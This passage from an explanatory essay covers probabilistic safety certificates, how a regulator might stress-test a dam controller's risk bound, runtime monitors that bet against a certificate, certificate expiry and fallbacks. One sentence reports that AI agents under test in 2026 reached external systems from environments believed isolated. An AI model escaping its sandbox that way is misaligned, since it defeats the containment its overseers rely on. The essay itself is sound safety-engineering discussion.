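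Work on probabilities is at an earlier stage. *Quantitative Supermartingale Certificates* (Abate, Giacobbe and Roy, 2025) extends one of the main methods. The method gives every state of a system a danger score that is never negative and is at least 1 outside some safe region. If the expected score after the next step is no higher than the current score everywhere in the region, the chance of ever leaving the region is at most the starting score. A score that behaves this way is called a supermartingale. The bound covers an unlimited future, although the verifier has to check only one step at a time.

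One of their examples is a counter that starts at 10, moves up by one with probability 0.51 and down by one with probability 0.49, and stops if it reaches 0. Suppose reaching 0 is the safe outcome. The true chance of never reaching it is about 33%. If the safe region is everything below 50, the certified bound is 38%. Extending the region to everything below 100 lowers the bound to about 34%. Under a limit of 35%, the gatekeeper would reject the counter with the first certificate and accept it with the second, even though the counter is the same.

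Abate and colleagues prove that, for a large class of specifications, some region always gives a bound as close to the true probability as the designer wants. Their prototype found bounds for several systems with infinitely many states that earlier tools couldn't handle. This is progress on the verifier, but it assumes the probabilities for each step are already known, and for a dam, finding them is most of the work.

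ARIA funds theoretical research in this area, including a University of Kent project on the quantitative analysis of probabilistic programs. It also supports a team that has interviewed more than 80 people who work in pharmaceutical supply chains and built mathematical models of their processes. ARIA has not yet reported that any of these projects has produced a certified bound on the risk of physical harm.

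### What a reviewer can check

Until such bounds have a track record, a regulator reviewing plan B should first ask the developer for an estimate of e, with reasons. The most useful evidence would be how often the same team's earlier models turned out to be wrong. If the developer has no such record, the regulator could assume a high figure, such as 1 in 100, which would give developers a reason to start keeping one. It would also help if a second team built its own model without seeing the first, provided the two teams don't share data and habits of thought. Ord and colleagues also suggest a "red" team whose job is to argue that the danger is real.

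Next, the reviewer can widen the credal set and see whether the plan still passes. Suppose the limit for certified bounds is 1 in 1,000 a season:

| Assumption in the model | Plan B's bound for the season | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 1 in 10,000 | Passes |
| Storms up to twice as likely | 1 in 5,000 | Passes |
| Sensor fails up to ten times as often | 1 in 1,000 | Just passes |
| Sensor fails in up to half of all storms | 1 in 100 | Fails |

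The last row matters most. The original credal set covered uncertainty about how often storms happen, but the model left out any effect of storms on the sensor. If lightning can knock out the sensor, the bound is 100 times too low. The reviewer should ask for storm records before worrying about the exact number of storms.

This check covers only the assumptions that somebody thinks to question. In 2026, AI agents under test reached external systems from environments their developers believed were isolated, which shows how a false assumption outside the model can make a guarantee fail.

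Monitoring can catch some of these failures while the plan is running. *Runtime Monitoring of Supermartingale Certificates* (Giacobbe, Henzinger and colleagues, 2026) describes the first general method for monitoring the danger-score certificates above. The method is similar to betting that the certificate is wrong. In the paper's example, a robot moves towards a target in small steps and slips backwards a quarter of the time. A slip scores +3/4 and a forward step −1/4, so the average score is zero if the model is accurate.

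Suppose the monitor starts with £1 and always stakes the maximum. Each slip multiplies its money by 1.75, and each forward step multiplies it by 0.75. If the robot slips a quarter of the time, the expected multiplier is 0.25 × 1.75 + 0.75 × 0.75 = 1, so the money doesn't grow on average. If the robot reaches a hill where it slips half the time, the money tends to grow and typically passes £100 after about 34 steps, at which point the monitor raises the alarm. If the certificate is valid, the chance that the money ever reaches £100 is at most 1%.

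That 1% limits false alarms but doesn't guarantee that the monitor will detect violations, since a monitor that never placed a bet would also stay within the limit. In tests on standard examples, Giacobbe and colleagues found that their monitor detected violations when conditions changed, and that it found local ones more easily if its bets gave extra weight to recent observations and nearby states. At the dam, a monitor could detect a worn sensor from its frequent small failures. It would provide little evidence about how the dam behaves in a once-in-a-century storm until one arrived.

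Certificates should also expire. If the model has a 1 in 100,000 chance of becoming inaccurate each day, the chance that it is inaccurate is 1 in 10,000 after ten days and 1 in 1,000 by the end of the season. A short-lived certificate limits how long the town relies on an inaccurate model, but only if the reviewers look at new evidence when the developer applies for renewal. Otherwise the verifier will prove the same bound again in the same faulty model.

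When the monitor raises an alarm or a certificate expires, a fallback has to take over. Switching the system off may be dangerous, as Dalrymple and colleagues note of a self-driving car in traffic. The dam needs a fallback that works during a flood, because the river keeps flowing when the controller is off. The fallback shouldn't depend on the assumption that has just failed, so a fixed overflow channel that needs neither power nor data would be much better than a second computer that reads the same sensor.

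The regulator can include these precautions in the original sum. Suppose the monitor and the overflow channel together would prevent a flood in nine out of ten cases where the model is wrong. The allowance for model error would then fall from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000, and plan B's total from 1.1 in 1,000 to 2 in 10,000. The developer would need evidence for the nine-in-ten figure, but engineers can test it by feeding the system false readings, unlike a 1 in 10,000 chance of a flood.
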